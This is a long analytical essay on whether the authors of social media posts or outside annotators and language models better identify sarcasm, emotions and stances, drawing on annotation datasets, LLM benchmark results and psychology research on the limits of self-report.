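Datasets that use hashtags as the author's label give a very different picture of how well readers do. In 2013 Ellen Riloff and colleagues collected 1,600 tweets with #sarcasm or #sarcastic and 1,600 without. They deleted the tags and had three annotators label what was left. Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve 1,832 of these tweets when they compared the annotators' labels with the missing tags:

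| | Had a tag | Had no tag |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotators: sarcastic** | 345 | 26 |
| **Annotators: not sarcastic** | 486 | 975 |

Annotators judged 486 of the tagged tweets non-sarcastic, which is the 58% mentioned earlier. That figure is fairly stable across samples. Oprea and Magdy had earlier found 53% in a smaller sample of the same data, and Riloff's own figure, quoted by Swanson and colleagues, works out at 55%.

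Oprea and Magdy take this as a reason to doubt that annotators can detect intended sarcasm. We can't tell from the figure alone whether the tags or the annotators were wrong, but the table shows that neither can substitute for the other. If a program reproduced the hashtags perfectly, the annotators would reject more than half of the tweets it called sarcastic.

The errors also have a different shape from those in the author-labelled datasets.

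| Where the author's label comes from | Sarcasm missed | Sarcasm wrongly seen |
|---|---|---|
| iSarcasm: old tweets chosen by their authors | 26 of 87 (30%) | 50 of 372 (13%) |
| iSarcasmEval: texts written on request | 39 of 200 (20%) | 164 of 1,200 (14%) |
| Riloff data: hashtags, since deleted | 486 of 831 (58%) | 26 of 1,001 (3%) |

People probably make their sarcasm plainer when asked to write it, which would explain why readers missed less of it in iSarcasmEval. None of the tweets in iSarcasm had the usual sarcasm tags, so tags seem to mark a special kind of sarcasm. The rate at which readers miss sarcasm therefore depends heavily on how researchers collected the texts.

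The low rate of false alarms in the Riloff data also suggests that the earlier calculation was somewhat pessimistic. Tweets picked more or less at random are often plainly sincere, and these annotators rarely labeled them sarcastic. At their error rates, with sarcasm in 5% of posts, precision would be 0.46 instead of 0.22. More than half of the "sarcastic" labels would still be wrong, and the annotators would miss most of the sarcasm.

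### Easier to predict, but not truer

Jang and Frassinelli built the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, which avoids some of these problems. They asked 188 people to imagine a series of situations involving someone called Steve and to type what they would say to him. In one, Steve gives you a watering can for your birthday, although you don't own any plants. One person answered, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower."

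Once they had written all their replies, people rated each one on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "completely" sarcastic. They didn't know in advance that they would be rating sarcasm, so they had no reason to exaggerate it. Another 872 people then read the same situations and rated the replies as observers, which produced 7,040 replies with labels from both sides. The writers' labels came directly from them, with no linguist interpreting what they meant, but the conversations were imaginary. Writers rated 31% of the replies as sarcastic and observers 34%, though not necessarily the same replies.

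Jang and Frassinelli then trained three small language models on the replies, once with the writers' labels and once with the observers'. All three did better with the observers' labels. BERT, for example, reached an F1 of 0.73 on the observers' labels and 0.68 on the writers'. These models are old, but the comparison between labels is still useful.

We should expect observers' labels to be easier for models to predict even if the writers were right every time. Observers and models both had only the situation and the reply, while writers also knew what they had been thinking. The observers' labels also pooled several people's ratings, which smooths out individual quirks, and the models had about 9% more examples to work with when predicting them. The models' greater success with observers' labels therefore doesn't show that those labels are better.

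Suppose someone labels a post sarcastic whenever it contains an exclamation mark. A program could learn this rule perfectly and score an F1 of 1.0, but the labels would still be useless as a record of sarcasm. Predictability shows only that a label follows some pattern in the input, which may not be the pattern the researcher cares about.

A label isn't more accurate because it is harder to predict. Oprea and Magdy report that programs with F1 scores of up to 0.874 on older datasets scored at most 0.364 on iSarcasm, and suggest that the older datasets were biased or too obvious. That may well be true, but F1 also falls when sarcasm is rarer. A program that called every tweet sarcastic would have scored about 0.72 on the hashtag dataset behind the 0.874, but 0.32 on the iSarcasm test tweets. The lower rate of sarcasm in iSarcasm therefore explains a good part of the drop, though 0.364 is still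 a very poor score.

How predictable a label is also depends on the program's input. Some of the programs in Oprea and Magdy's 2019 study were given only an author's earlier tweets, not the tweet being classified. On the hashtag dataset, one of these scored 0.922, compared with 0.863 for a program given the tweet itself. On the annotators' labels in the Riloff data, none of them scored above 0.55, although the rarity of sarcasm there accounts for some of the difference. Ranking labels by predictability alone could therefore give different results for different inputs.

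Observers' labels may still be a decent way to train a program to recognize what authors mean. Jang and Frassinelli also tested their models on the author-labelled texts of iSarcasmEval. In five of six comparisons, the model trained on observers' labels did slightly better than the one trained on writers' labels, and the sixth was a tie. The scores were all poor, at 0.54 or below, and the texts were quite unlike conversations with Steve, so this only hints that the best labels for training need not come from the same people as the best labels for testing.

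### Newer language models

*SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested large language models on 299 of the iSarcasmEval texts. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with an F1 of 0.40 with instructions alone and 0.52 when it also saw two labelled examples. With the examples, it found 90% of the sarcastic texts, more than the human majority had found in the full test. But only 37% of the texts it called sarcastic were sarcastic according to their authors, which means it wrongly flagged about 22% of the non-sarcastic texts, compared with 14% for people. This may be partly because the instructions began by announcing a sarcasm classification task, which encourages sarcastic readings.

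That result is out of date, as GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old. Scores for 2025 and 2026 models on iSarcasmEval are hard to find. The closest 2025 paper is *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, which uses Reddit comments whose writers tagged their own sarcasm. GPT-4 scored about 0.75 without examples, and a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained for the task scored about 0.83. Both models were already old when the paper came out, and tags have the problems described above.

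Most other recent work tests models against labels from outside annotators. *SEVADE* (2025) compares models including GPT-5 on four datasets, all labelled by annotators. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) reports an average of about 0.73 for GPT-4.1-mini on three datasets, none of which has author labels like iSarcasm's. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), studies of language models and sarcasm mostly use two datasets, SemEval-2018 and MUStARD. The MUStARD labels come from people watching clips of television comedies such as *Friends*, not from the scriptwriters, and the two annotators' agreement on most of the clips was low (kappa 0.23). *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) had models sort the same clips into seven kinds of sarcasm or none. The most accurate model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet,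 matched the annotators on 57% of them.

Current models may do far better than GPT-4 Turbo did, and this would be easy to test. A higher score on iSarcasmEval would still need careful interpretation, because some of its labels look wrong and some of its texts don't contain enough information for anyone to judge them correctly. No model could tell from a polite thank-you tweet alone that there had been a row about a flight to Singapore, but it might if it could also read what the writer had posted an hour earlier. Jang, Jakob and Frassinelli (2024), in *Context vs. Human Disagreement in Sarcasm Detection*, found that context generally helps both people and language models identify sarcasm. The iSarcasmEval organisers recommended that future datasets include authors' previous posts and backgrounds. Testing models on such a dataset would show how much of the remaining gap between authors and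 outsiders comes from poor reading and how much from missing information.

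## How well can outsiders tell what an author felt or believed?

People who write sarcastically usually want somebody to notice, so they tend to leave clues. But someone who writes a post in a foul mood, or while holding strong views on vaccines, may have no wish to show it. We might therefore expect outsiders to do worse at judging feelings and opinions than at spotting sarcasm. Their scores are generally lower, but the raw numbers can mislead because they depend heavily on how many labels people choose from and exactly what researchers ask.

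### Twenty-eight emotions and a majority vote

In one of the most direct tests, Li and colleagues had 123 Americans upload 729 of their own social media posts and tick every emotion each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same. Li and colleagues took a majority vote within each group, scored it against the authors' labels one emotion at a time, and averaged the scores. This macro average gives a rare emotion like relief as much weight as a common one like joy.

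| | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotators sharing the author's demographics** | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| **Other annotators** | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| **Language models** | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

These scores are poor. On at least half of the posts, the vote of the annotators who differed from the author included none of the emotions the author had ticked.

The models beat people only on recall. Their precision was no better than that of the annotators who resembled the author, so they found more of the authors' emotions largely by selecting more labels. Authors called 6.3% of their posts neutral, but the models' vote labeled only one post out of 729 (0.1%) neutral.

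Voting accounts for some of the low recall. Suppose an author ticks "excitement", and each of three annotators has a 35% chance of ticking it too, because the post could equally suggest "joy" or "optimism". If they choose independently, the chance that at least two of them tick "excitement" is:

3 × 0.35² × 0.65 + 0.35³ = 0.28

The vote finds the author's emotion less often than a single annotator does. Voting improves recall only when each voter is more likely than not to find the label, which is difficult with 28 overlapping labels. The five models agreed with each other more than the people did, so voting lost fewer of their labels. When Li and colleagues scored annotators individually, average recall was 0.39 for those who resembled the author and 0.35 for the others. They averaged these figures over posts instead of emotions, so they are only roughly comparable with those in the table.

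Near-synonyms among the labels explain only part of the disagreement between annotators and authors. When Li and colleagues merged the 28 labels into seven groups, such as joy, anger and sadness, F1 rose to 0.54 for the models, 0.47 for annotators who resembled the author and 0.45 for the rest. Both groups of annotators still had a recall of about 0.4, so they missed more than half of what the authors reported. Resembling the author gave only a small advantage throughout, and telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

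### Felt, expressed and perceived

Li and colleagues wanted to learn about authors' private states, but they asked authors which emotions a post expressed. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, asked about both. They had people in the UK and Ireland recall an event that had made them feel a particular emotion, such as fear or joy, and supply a post they had written about it, with a picture. For 7,200 posts, the writers labelled the emotion they had felt at the event and, separately, the one they had expressed in the post.

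In about 10% of posts, the main emotion the author felt differed from the main emotion expressed. The share was 2% for posts expressing joy and 15% for those expressing disgust. Li and colleagues would therefore probably have obtained similar but not identical labels by asking about feelings. The true share may be higher than 10%, because people who answer both questions in one sitting may try to be consistent.

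Three readers then tried to reconstruct the authors' answers for 1,440 of the posts. With six emotions to choose from, individual readers had an F1 of 0.47 against the authors, and a majority vote raised it only to 0.48. Readers matched each other better than they matched the authors, with an F1 of 0.57 between pairs of readers. The difference was largest for joy, where F1 was 0.82 between readers and 0.58 between readers and authors. As with sarcasm, readers share an impression of the post that differs from the author's, so voting can't correct it.

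On the social network Vent, users tag their posts with an emotion, which comes closer to recording a mood as the writer reports it. Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues showed 2,640 of these posts to hired readers, with five readers for each post. Choosing from 88 emotions, readers picked the writer's own tag 11% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. When they only had to match one of nine broad categories, they were right 34% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

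Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues also tested a program trained on the writers' tags. It predicted the writers' categories slightly better than the readers did, with an F1 of 0.40 against 0.38. It predicted the readers' labels better still, with an F1 of 0.47, though it had never trained on them. As with observers' labels of sarcasm, this is probably because the program and the readers both had only the words to go on.

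*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compares participants' own emotion labels in staged customer-service chats with those of three outside annotators. The match was similarly weak, with agreement averaging 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa.

### Testing the case for author labels

Ma and colleagues draw the boldest conclusion from this kind of comparison, stating in their title that authors should label their own documents. Three of them work for the company whose chatbot supplied the data, and the paper promotes a labelling service. These interests are a good reason to check the results, though not to dismiss them.

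Their main comparison uses 1,962 multiple-choice questions, six for each of 327 chatbot users. Most were about how the user felt, and each had four options. Outsiders read the conversation and guessed which option the user had chosen. The outsiders were 196 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, three open language models, and 30 "experts", volunteers the researchers found by word of mouth and briefed individually. The experts answered only 300 of the questions.

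Models and experts each agreed with the authors about 43% of the time, and crowd workers 33% of the time. Chance would give 25%. Correcting for chance as kappa does turns 43% into about 0.24 and 33% into 0.11, so these results look similar to the customer-service ones. Ma and colleagues report 42.76% for models and 42.33% for experts in a table, but swap the two figures in their prose. The discrepancy doesn't matter, because a gap of half a point is too small to be meaningful with 300 questions.

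The crowd workers' 33% may reflect low effort more than the limits of outsiders. They took nine minutes on average to answer 30 questions, each with a conversation to read first, and Ma and colleagues concede that the workers probably didn't read everything. Agreement within each group was also low, with a kappa of 0.36 for the models, 0.12 for the experts and 0.07 for the crowd workers. When all three models agreed, they matched the author only about half the time. When three experts agreed, they matched the author 63% of the time, but this happened on just 46 questions, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 49% to 77%.

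The questions are a bigger problem. A language model wrote each one, along with its four options, after reading the user's message. One user who wanted to know whether coffee used as hair dye would stain clothes was asked how they felt about their hair possibly smelling of coffee. The options were "Frustrated", "A bit annoyed", "Neutral" and "Wanting to avoid it". Someone who is a bit annoyed by a smell presumably also wants to avoid it, so an outsider could understand the user perfectly and still pick the wrong option. Another user asked "How to make a blanket?" and then had to say whether the motive was relaxation, a gift, personal use or curiosity. An outsider couldn't tell which from the message. None of the examples in the paper lets the user answer "none of these", so some author labels may record the least bad option instead of a feeling.

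Ma and colleagues tried to show that authors' answers carry information, because agreement with authors is meaningless if their answers are noise. They had a language model predict a user's answer to one question from five other questions, answered either by that user or by outsiders guessing what the user would say. The largest model was right 46.9% of the time with the user's own answers, 43.6% with the experts' guesses and 40.8% with the crowd workers'.

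This test favours author labels because the answer to predict is itself an author label. A user who always clicks the most cheerful option without reading the question would be easy to predict from earlier clicks, but we would learn nothing about their feelings from those answers. Similarly, a crowd worker's own earlier answers would probably be the best guide to that worker's next one. The benefit was also small. The same three models averaged about 43% with no earlier answers and about 45% with five of the user's own.

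The paper reports a 537% improvement in how often people clicked on advertisements. Users clicked on 7.52% of the advertisements from the company's system, which learned partly from author labels, and 1.40% of another firm's banners. The company's rate was 5.4 times as high, which is an increase of 437%, not 537%. But the two systems also differed in other ways. The company's system drew on its own product catalogue and used a language model to rewrite each advertisement to suit the conversation, while the other firm chose banners by matching keywords. To measure the effect of the author labels, the company would have had to run its own system twice, once with author labels and once with outsiders' labels.

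The paper still supports the finding that outsiders who read a short conversation with a chatbot can guess the user's reported feelings only slightly better than chance. It doesn't show that the reports were true.

### The "writer's perspective" without any writers

Ma and colleagues also cite Buechel and Hahn's *Readers vs. Writers vs. Texts* (2017) for the claim that annotators produce better labels when they consider the author's viewpoint. The experiment behind this claim is easy to misread. Buechel and Hahn took 40 sentences from film reviews and 40 from general English, and recruited 80 people for each of six surveys. Depending on the survey, people rated the emotion the author expressed, the emotion the sentence conveyed, or how they themselves felt after reading it.

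For the film reviews, people agreed most when they rated the author's emotion. The average correlation between one rater and the rest was 0.53, compared with about 0.40 for the other two questions. This is unsurprising, since critics generally make it plain whether they liked the film, while readers' own reactions vary. For general English, no question had clearly higher agreement. No author of any sentence took part, so the correlations measure only how much the raters agreed with each other.

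The reader's perspective did slightly better in EmoBank, the much larger collection that followed. But Buechel and Hahn had changed the question to ask what an average reader would feel instead of what the rater felt, which may be enough to explain the reversal. Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues cite EmoBank as evidence that readers' perspectives are superior, so Buechel and Hahn's work is now used to support both sides, although neither study included the people who wrote the texts.

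### Opinions on Twitter and in surveys

Opinions should be easier to infer than moods, because people often write to make their opinions known. Researchers call inferring whether a writer is for or against something "stance detection", and some hope it could supplement or replace opinion polls. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) compared the stances labelled in people's tweets with the views those people reported in a large American survey from 2020 and early 2021. Some respondents had given their Twitter names, and five of the researchers labelled 1,372 tweets by 1,129 of them as for, against or neutral on Donald Trump, masks, lockdowns or vaccines.

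Among respondents whose survey answers didn't count as neutral, the labels "pro-Trump", "anti-mask", "anti-vaccine" and "anti-lockdown" matched those answers more than 90% of the time. But about 30% of the people labelled pro-mask or pro-vaccine had given anti-mask or anti-vaccine answers, and about 25% of those labelled anti-Trump had said they supported Trump.

As with sarcasm, these error rates depend on the mix of people in the sample. Joseph and colleagues deliberately chose similar numbers of supporters, opponents and neutral people. When 70% of pro-mask labels are right in a balanced sample, there are 0.43 wrong labels for every right one. But among the survey's Twitter users as a whole, 66% were pro-mask and only 15% were anti-mask. With those proportions and the same tendency to err, the share of correct pro-mask labels would be roughly:

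66 / (66 + 15 × 0.43) = 0.91

Outsiders can identify a definite opinion on masks from a single tweet fairly well, at least when they are careful researchers rather than hurried crowd workers.

The annotators identified almost none of the respondents who counted as neutral in the survey, on any of the four topics. This was partly because of how neutrality was defined. Joseph and colleagues counted people as neutral on vaccines if they were "somewhat likely" to get one, so an annotator who labelled such a person's friendly tweet about vaccines "pro" hadn't really misread it. Timing mattered too, because many people answered the survey while they were still making up their minds and tweeted months later, when they had decided.

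But changes of mind don't explain all of the mismatch. Joseph and colleagues also compared survey answers that the same person gave at different times. These agreed with each other much more often than a tweet agreed with a survey answer, even over the same gap in time.

Annotators had particular trouble with tweets about lockdowns, some of which didn't show what the writer thought of the policy. About 6% mentioned homeschooling, for example, and most of these came from exhausted parents, who may still have thought the lockdown necessary. Neither annotator felt very confident about roughly three-fifths of the lockdown tweets, and their agreement on these was only 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha.

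### What outsiders are missing

Readers often don't know what happened to the author. Bagdon and colleagues had both authors and readers describe the event behind each post, and used a program to measure how similar the two descriptions were. Readers' F1 for the author's emotion was 0.34 in the quarter of cases where the descriptions differed most, and 0.61 in the quarter where they were most alike. This could be because clear posts make both the event and the emotion obvious. But Bagdon and colleagues also trained one model on the posts and another on the authors' descriptions of the events, with the names of the target emotions removed. F1 was 0.51 with the posts and 0.60 with the descriptions, so some of the information missing from the posts does seem to be about the event.

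Annotators also lacked context in the study by Li and colleagues, where many of the worst mismatches were Reddit comments shown without the rest of the thread.

Even a reader who knows what happened may not know what it meant to the author. Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022), in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, collected descriptions of events from people who named the emotion they had felt at the time. According to *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025), the collection has 6,600 descriptions, and five readers each tried to identify the emotion in 1,200 of them. One person wrote, "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt." *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) reports that most readers thought the author had felt sad, but the author had felt proud. The readers imagined someone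 with no control over what was happening, while the author remembered being in charge of it.

Authors also don't always express everything they feel. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022) cites an earlier comparison by Kajiwara and colleagues, in which readers tended to underestimate the strength of writers' feelings, especially anger and trust. In Bagdon and colleagues' study, authors tended to leave negative feelings out of their posts but rarely added feelings they hadn't had. When the main emotion an author expressed differed from the main one they had felt, readers' F1 was 0.25 lower than usual, even though readers only had to identify the expressed emotion.

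People may hold back opinions too. When annotators and the survey disagreed about someone's politics, the tweet usually looked more liberal than the survey answer. Joseph and colleagues note that Twitter leaned left at the time, which may have influenced what people were willing to post. If so, the annotators read the tweets correctly but misjudged the people who wrote them, assuming those people were more honest in the survey.

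Finally, people use emotion words differently. In the study by Li and colleagues, one author wrote a post introducing a pet dove called Toki, added a smiley face, and labelled the post "love", "excitement" and "optimism". A reader might well have chosen "joy" or "pride" for the same feeling. Vent offers its users about 700 emotions, and the program that Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained tended not to distinguish between "sleepy", "exhausted" and "tired". They also suggest that Vent users may have developed their own habits in using the tags, which an outsider wouldn't know.

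Merging similar labels removes many of these disagreements about words, and on Vent it tripled readers' success. A more demanding check avoids emotion words altogether. Bagdon and colleagues asked authors to answer 21 plainer questions about the event on a five-point scale, such as how sudden or pleasant it was and how much control they had. Readers then guessed the authors' answers. They did reasonably well on a few questions, including the one about pleasantness, but overall they did no better than someone who ignored the posts and always gave the average answer to each question.

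## When are authors poor or dishonest witnesses to their own meaning?

Most of the comparisons so far took the author's answer as correct and counted how often other people missed it. But the student who posted "I love morning classes" could give a wrong answer about her own post. She might not know what she thinks. She might know what she meant but wrongly believe her words conveyed it. If someone asks her a month later, she might misremember, and if the post has got her into trouble, she might lie. These failures make different labels unreliable, and fixing one can make another worse.

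### Causes, feelings and intentions

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) made the best-known case against trusting what people say about their own minds. In one experiment, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered.

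Nisbett and Wilson think people answer "why" questions by working out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, which a stranger could do just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in an experiment. Women read a job applicant's file, rated her, and said how much their ratings had been affected by certain details, such as her good looks or the coffee she had spilled on the interviewer's desk. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how details like these would affect their own judgment. The two groups gave very similar answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both were accurate about what had influenced the ratings of the applicant's intelligence but very inaccurate about what had made the readers like her.

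Nisbett and Wilson propose that a report should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. That would be a good test for author labels too, but it requires an independent measure of the truth, which researchers seldom have for a private state.

These experiments are mostly about causes. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also grant that people know their own "emotions, evaluations, and plans" better than observers do, and that someone may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention. So the student can probably say whether she was being sarcastic, but her explanation of why deserves less trust.

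The chatbot questions in Ma and colleagues' study mix intentions with causes. One user, who wanted a very warm indoor pool in Florida, had to say whether the need came from curiosity or from a wish for relaxation, stress relief or comfort. That user may have picked the motive that sounded most plausible, as an outsider would. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the doubts about self-knowledge, but reply that meaning is at least clearer to the author than to a proxy. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is compatible with that claim for intentions but not for causes.

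It is less clear how accurately people report their feelings. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson review, people who were afraid of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed calm. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than other people did, but they didn't report being less afraid. Either their fear had decreased and their reports didn't reflect it, or how close someone goes to a snake measures something other than fear.

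The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), doubts that people can reliably report even their current experience. In one of his examples, his wife tells him he seems angry about doing the dishes. He sincerely looks for anger and finds none, but he is wrong, because she can judge his mood from his face better than he can by introspection. The example assumes that she is right, which is the point in dispute, but most people who have lived with someone will recognise the situation.

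Authors may report their intentions more reliably than their feelings because people form intentions by deciding. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man going round town with a shopping list, followed by a detective who writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. An author who decides to be sarcastic is like the shopper, and an annotator is like the detective. If the post sounds sincere, the author has written it badly, but she isn't wrong about what she was trying to do. When she reports her intention later, she has to rely on memory, and her report can be wrong in the same way as the detective's.

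### Would authors notice if someone changed their answers?

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and others have tested how firmly people hold to answers they have just given. In their first experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants objected to only 13% of the swaps, and many explained a choice they hadn't made. Johansson and Hall call this effect choice blindness.

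Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people notice when their stated moral opinions are reversed. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate their agreement with a page of statements. A hidden paper slip then peeled away, exposing reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of e-mail now seemed to have wanted to permit it. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and they often argued well for the view they had just rejected. People with stronger opinions noticed more often, but even when people had chosen the end of the scale, they accepted about a third of the reversals.

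Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to the labelling of AI responses. Wu asked fifty people to choose the better of two responses, and four times showed each person the rejected response as their choice. Participants let 91% of the 200 swaps pass. One person had picked an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The replacement said that Lucifer was a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate. The participants were judging text they had not written, so the result is at least as worrying for outside annotators as for authors.

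But people who say nothing may still have noticed. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs on a screen and made eight swaps for each person. People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Once told about the trick, they could pick out more than four in five of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures, as pupils do in surprise, even when they said nothing. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

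Grassi and colleagues gave people five seconds to look at each picture and used no sleight of hand, so their result doesn't prove that the people in the park had noticed too. It does suggest that much apparent choice blindness is politeness or indifference. Wu is right that this makes no difference to a dataset, which ends up with the wrong label either way, and that is a reason not to show authors a suggested label and ask them to confirm it. But an author who notices a wrong label and says nothing still knows what she meant.

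None of these experiments altered what people had said in their own words, but Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) came closer in *Real-time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*. People wearing headphones named the colours in which words appeared on a screen, and the software sometimes replaced what they said with a similar word in their own voice. A person might say "grey" and hear "green". When the timing was good, people missed two thirds of the substitutions, and they usually took the inserted word for their own.

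Lind and colleagues conclude that speakers often have no detailed message in mind before they speak, and partly find out what they meant by listening to themselves. *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2015) defends this conclusion against other researchers' objections. If they are right, some author reports are interpretations from the start. But naming a colour takes very little planning, and someone who drafts a sarcastic post, rereads it and then publishes it has had far more opportunity to form a definite intention.

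### Right about the intention, wrong about the text

An author can know exactly what she meant and still misjudge what her words convey. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) showed this with sarcasm. In one of its five experiments, one student in each of 30 pairs communicated statements from a list of 20, on topics such as campus food and the weather, to the other by e-mail or by voice. Some statements were meant seriously and others sarcastically, and the senders predicted how often their partners would recognise the tone.

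| | Senders' prediction | Partners' actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Voice** | 78% | 73% |
| **E-mail** | 78% | 56% |

Readers identified the tone of the e-mails little better than by guessing, which would have been right about half the time, yet the senders expected e-mail to convey tone as well as speech. Kruger and colleagues think that senders "hear" their own tone as they read their message and forget that the reader can't. In a later experiment, they had some senders read their messages aloud in the opposite tone before predicting whether readers would recognize the intended one, which removed much of the overconfidence.

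The 56% figure is probably too low for ordinary writing, because the researchers supplied the statements and senders couldn't reword them to make the sarcasm plainer. In iSarcasm, people had written their own tweets. At the accuracy rates annotators achieved there, the annotators would have judged about 78% of tweets correctly in an equal mix of sarcastic and non-sarcastic ones.

*Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (Keysar and Henly, 2002) found the same kind of error in speech. Forty speakers each read a listener sentences they knew were ambiguous, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", and tried to convey one of the two meanings. Listeners misunderstood 39% of the sentences and were just as confident when wrong as when right, according to a university news report (Schonwald, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*).

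Schonwlad also writes that when speakers thought they had been understood, they were wrong 46% of the time. That can't be correct if listeners misunderstood only 39% overall, because speakers were seldom wrong when they thought they had failed. The numbers do fit if 46% is the share of misunderstandings that speakers failed to notice, and 12% is the share of successes they took for failures. Speakers would then have expected to be understood this often:

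0.61 × 0.88 + 0.39 × 0.46 = 0.72

They expected 72% and achieved 61%, which is a real but fairly modest overestimate.

Keysar and Henly also told other people what the speaker intended and had them judge whether the listener had understood. These overhearers didn't systematically overestimate the speaker's success. So knowing the intention isn't enough to cause the bias, which seems to come from being the speaker. A researcher who wants to know whether a tweet conveys its author's meaning could therefore ask someone else who has seen both the tweet and the author's explanation. The linguist who checked iSarcasm saw both, but judged whether the author's label was justified, not whether the tweet would convey the sarcasm.

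Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) argue in *The closeness-communication bias* that people overestimate how well they communicate, and do so more with close friends than with strangers. Such overestimates can have serious consequences. A study on the University of Chicago's *All research* page looked at junior doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming doctor didn't identify the information that the outgoing doctor thought most important, though both believed the handover had gone well.

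An overconfident author can still be a good source for speaker meaning, but she shouldn't judge whether readers ought to have noticed her irony.

### Answers that change with the question and the date

An author may also give different answers depending on how a researcher asks. *Self-Reports: How the Questions Shape the Answers* (Schwarz, 1999) gives many examples of this effect. In one survey that asked what is most important for children to learn, about 62% of people who were given a list chose "to think for themselves", but fewer than 5% of those who answered in their own words gave a similar answer.

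The numbers on a scale can matter as much as the words. In another survey that Schwarz describes, people rated how successful they had been in life. On a scale from 0 to 10, 34% rated themselves between 0 and 5, but on a scale from −5 to 5, only 13% chose the equivalent range of −5 to 0. People seem to have taken the low positive numbers to mean a lack of success and the negative numbers to mean outright failure.

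Author labels are open to the same effects. A writer who has to choose among four feelings may pick one she would not have thought of unprompted, and how many writers call their replies sarcastic may depend on whether the scale starts at 0 or −5. Wording affects outside annotators too, but researchers can give different annotators different versions of the question. An author who has already answered one version may try to be consistent when she sees the next.

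Delay also makes self-reports less reliable. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget what actually influenced them and cite the usual influences instead. People also misremember their opinions. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own views. Those who felt they had written freely moved towards the position in the essay. When Bem and McConnell asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held their new opinion all along. Students whose views hadn't changed remembered them accurately.

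In the same way, an author who now regrets a cruel post could honestly remember meaning it kindly. People who defend a wrong answer may even come to believe it. Wu cites studies in which people who accepted a swapped face as their own choice went on to prefer it, and people who accepted reversed political answers as their own shifted their voting intentions. If a researcher mistakenly tells an author that she labelled a post "sincere" and asks her to explain why, her later answers may be worse evidence of what she meant than her first one.

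Asking people what they meant immediately after they write reduces the reliance on memory. Ma and colleagues did this, but it meant letting a language model improvise the questions. Oprea and Magdy refused very recent tweets, which presumably stopped people from posting something new just to get paid, but also meant relying on their memory.

### When the author has a reason to lie

Even small payments can distort author reports. Ma and colleagues paid chatbot users eight cents an answer, and some users sent messages just to trigger more questions. The researchers excluded several thousand users, some because they were outside the United States and others for spam or suspicious patterns of use. People who click at random for the money add noise without favoring any label, but an author accused of abuse has a motive to say she was joking, whether or not she was, because that answer may get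 her out of trouble.

A simple model shows how much such a denial is worth as evidence. Suppose that everyone who was joking says so. People who meant the abuse will lie if they gain enough by it, and the smallest gain that would tempt them is spread evenly between £0 and £100. If a denial is worth £10 to them, 10% will lie, and if it is worth £90, 90% will. Let *p* be the probability that the author was joking, judged from everything except the denial, and let *d* be the share of people who meant it but deny it. After the denial, the probability that the author was joking is:

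p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Value of a denial | Share who lie (d) | Joking, if p was 50% | Joking, if p was 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **£10** | 10% | 91% | 71% |
| **£50** | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| **£90** | 90% | 53% | 22% |
| **£100 or more** | 100% | 50% | 20% |

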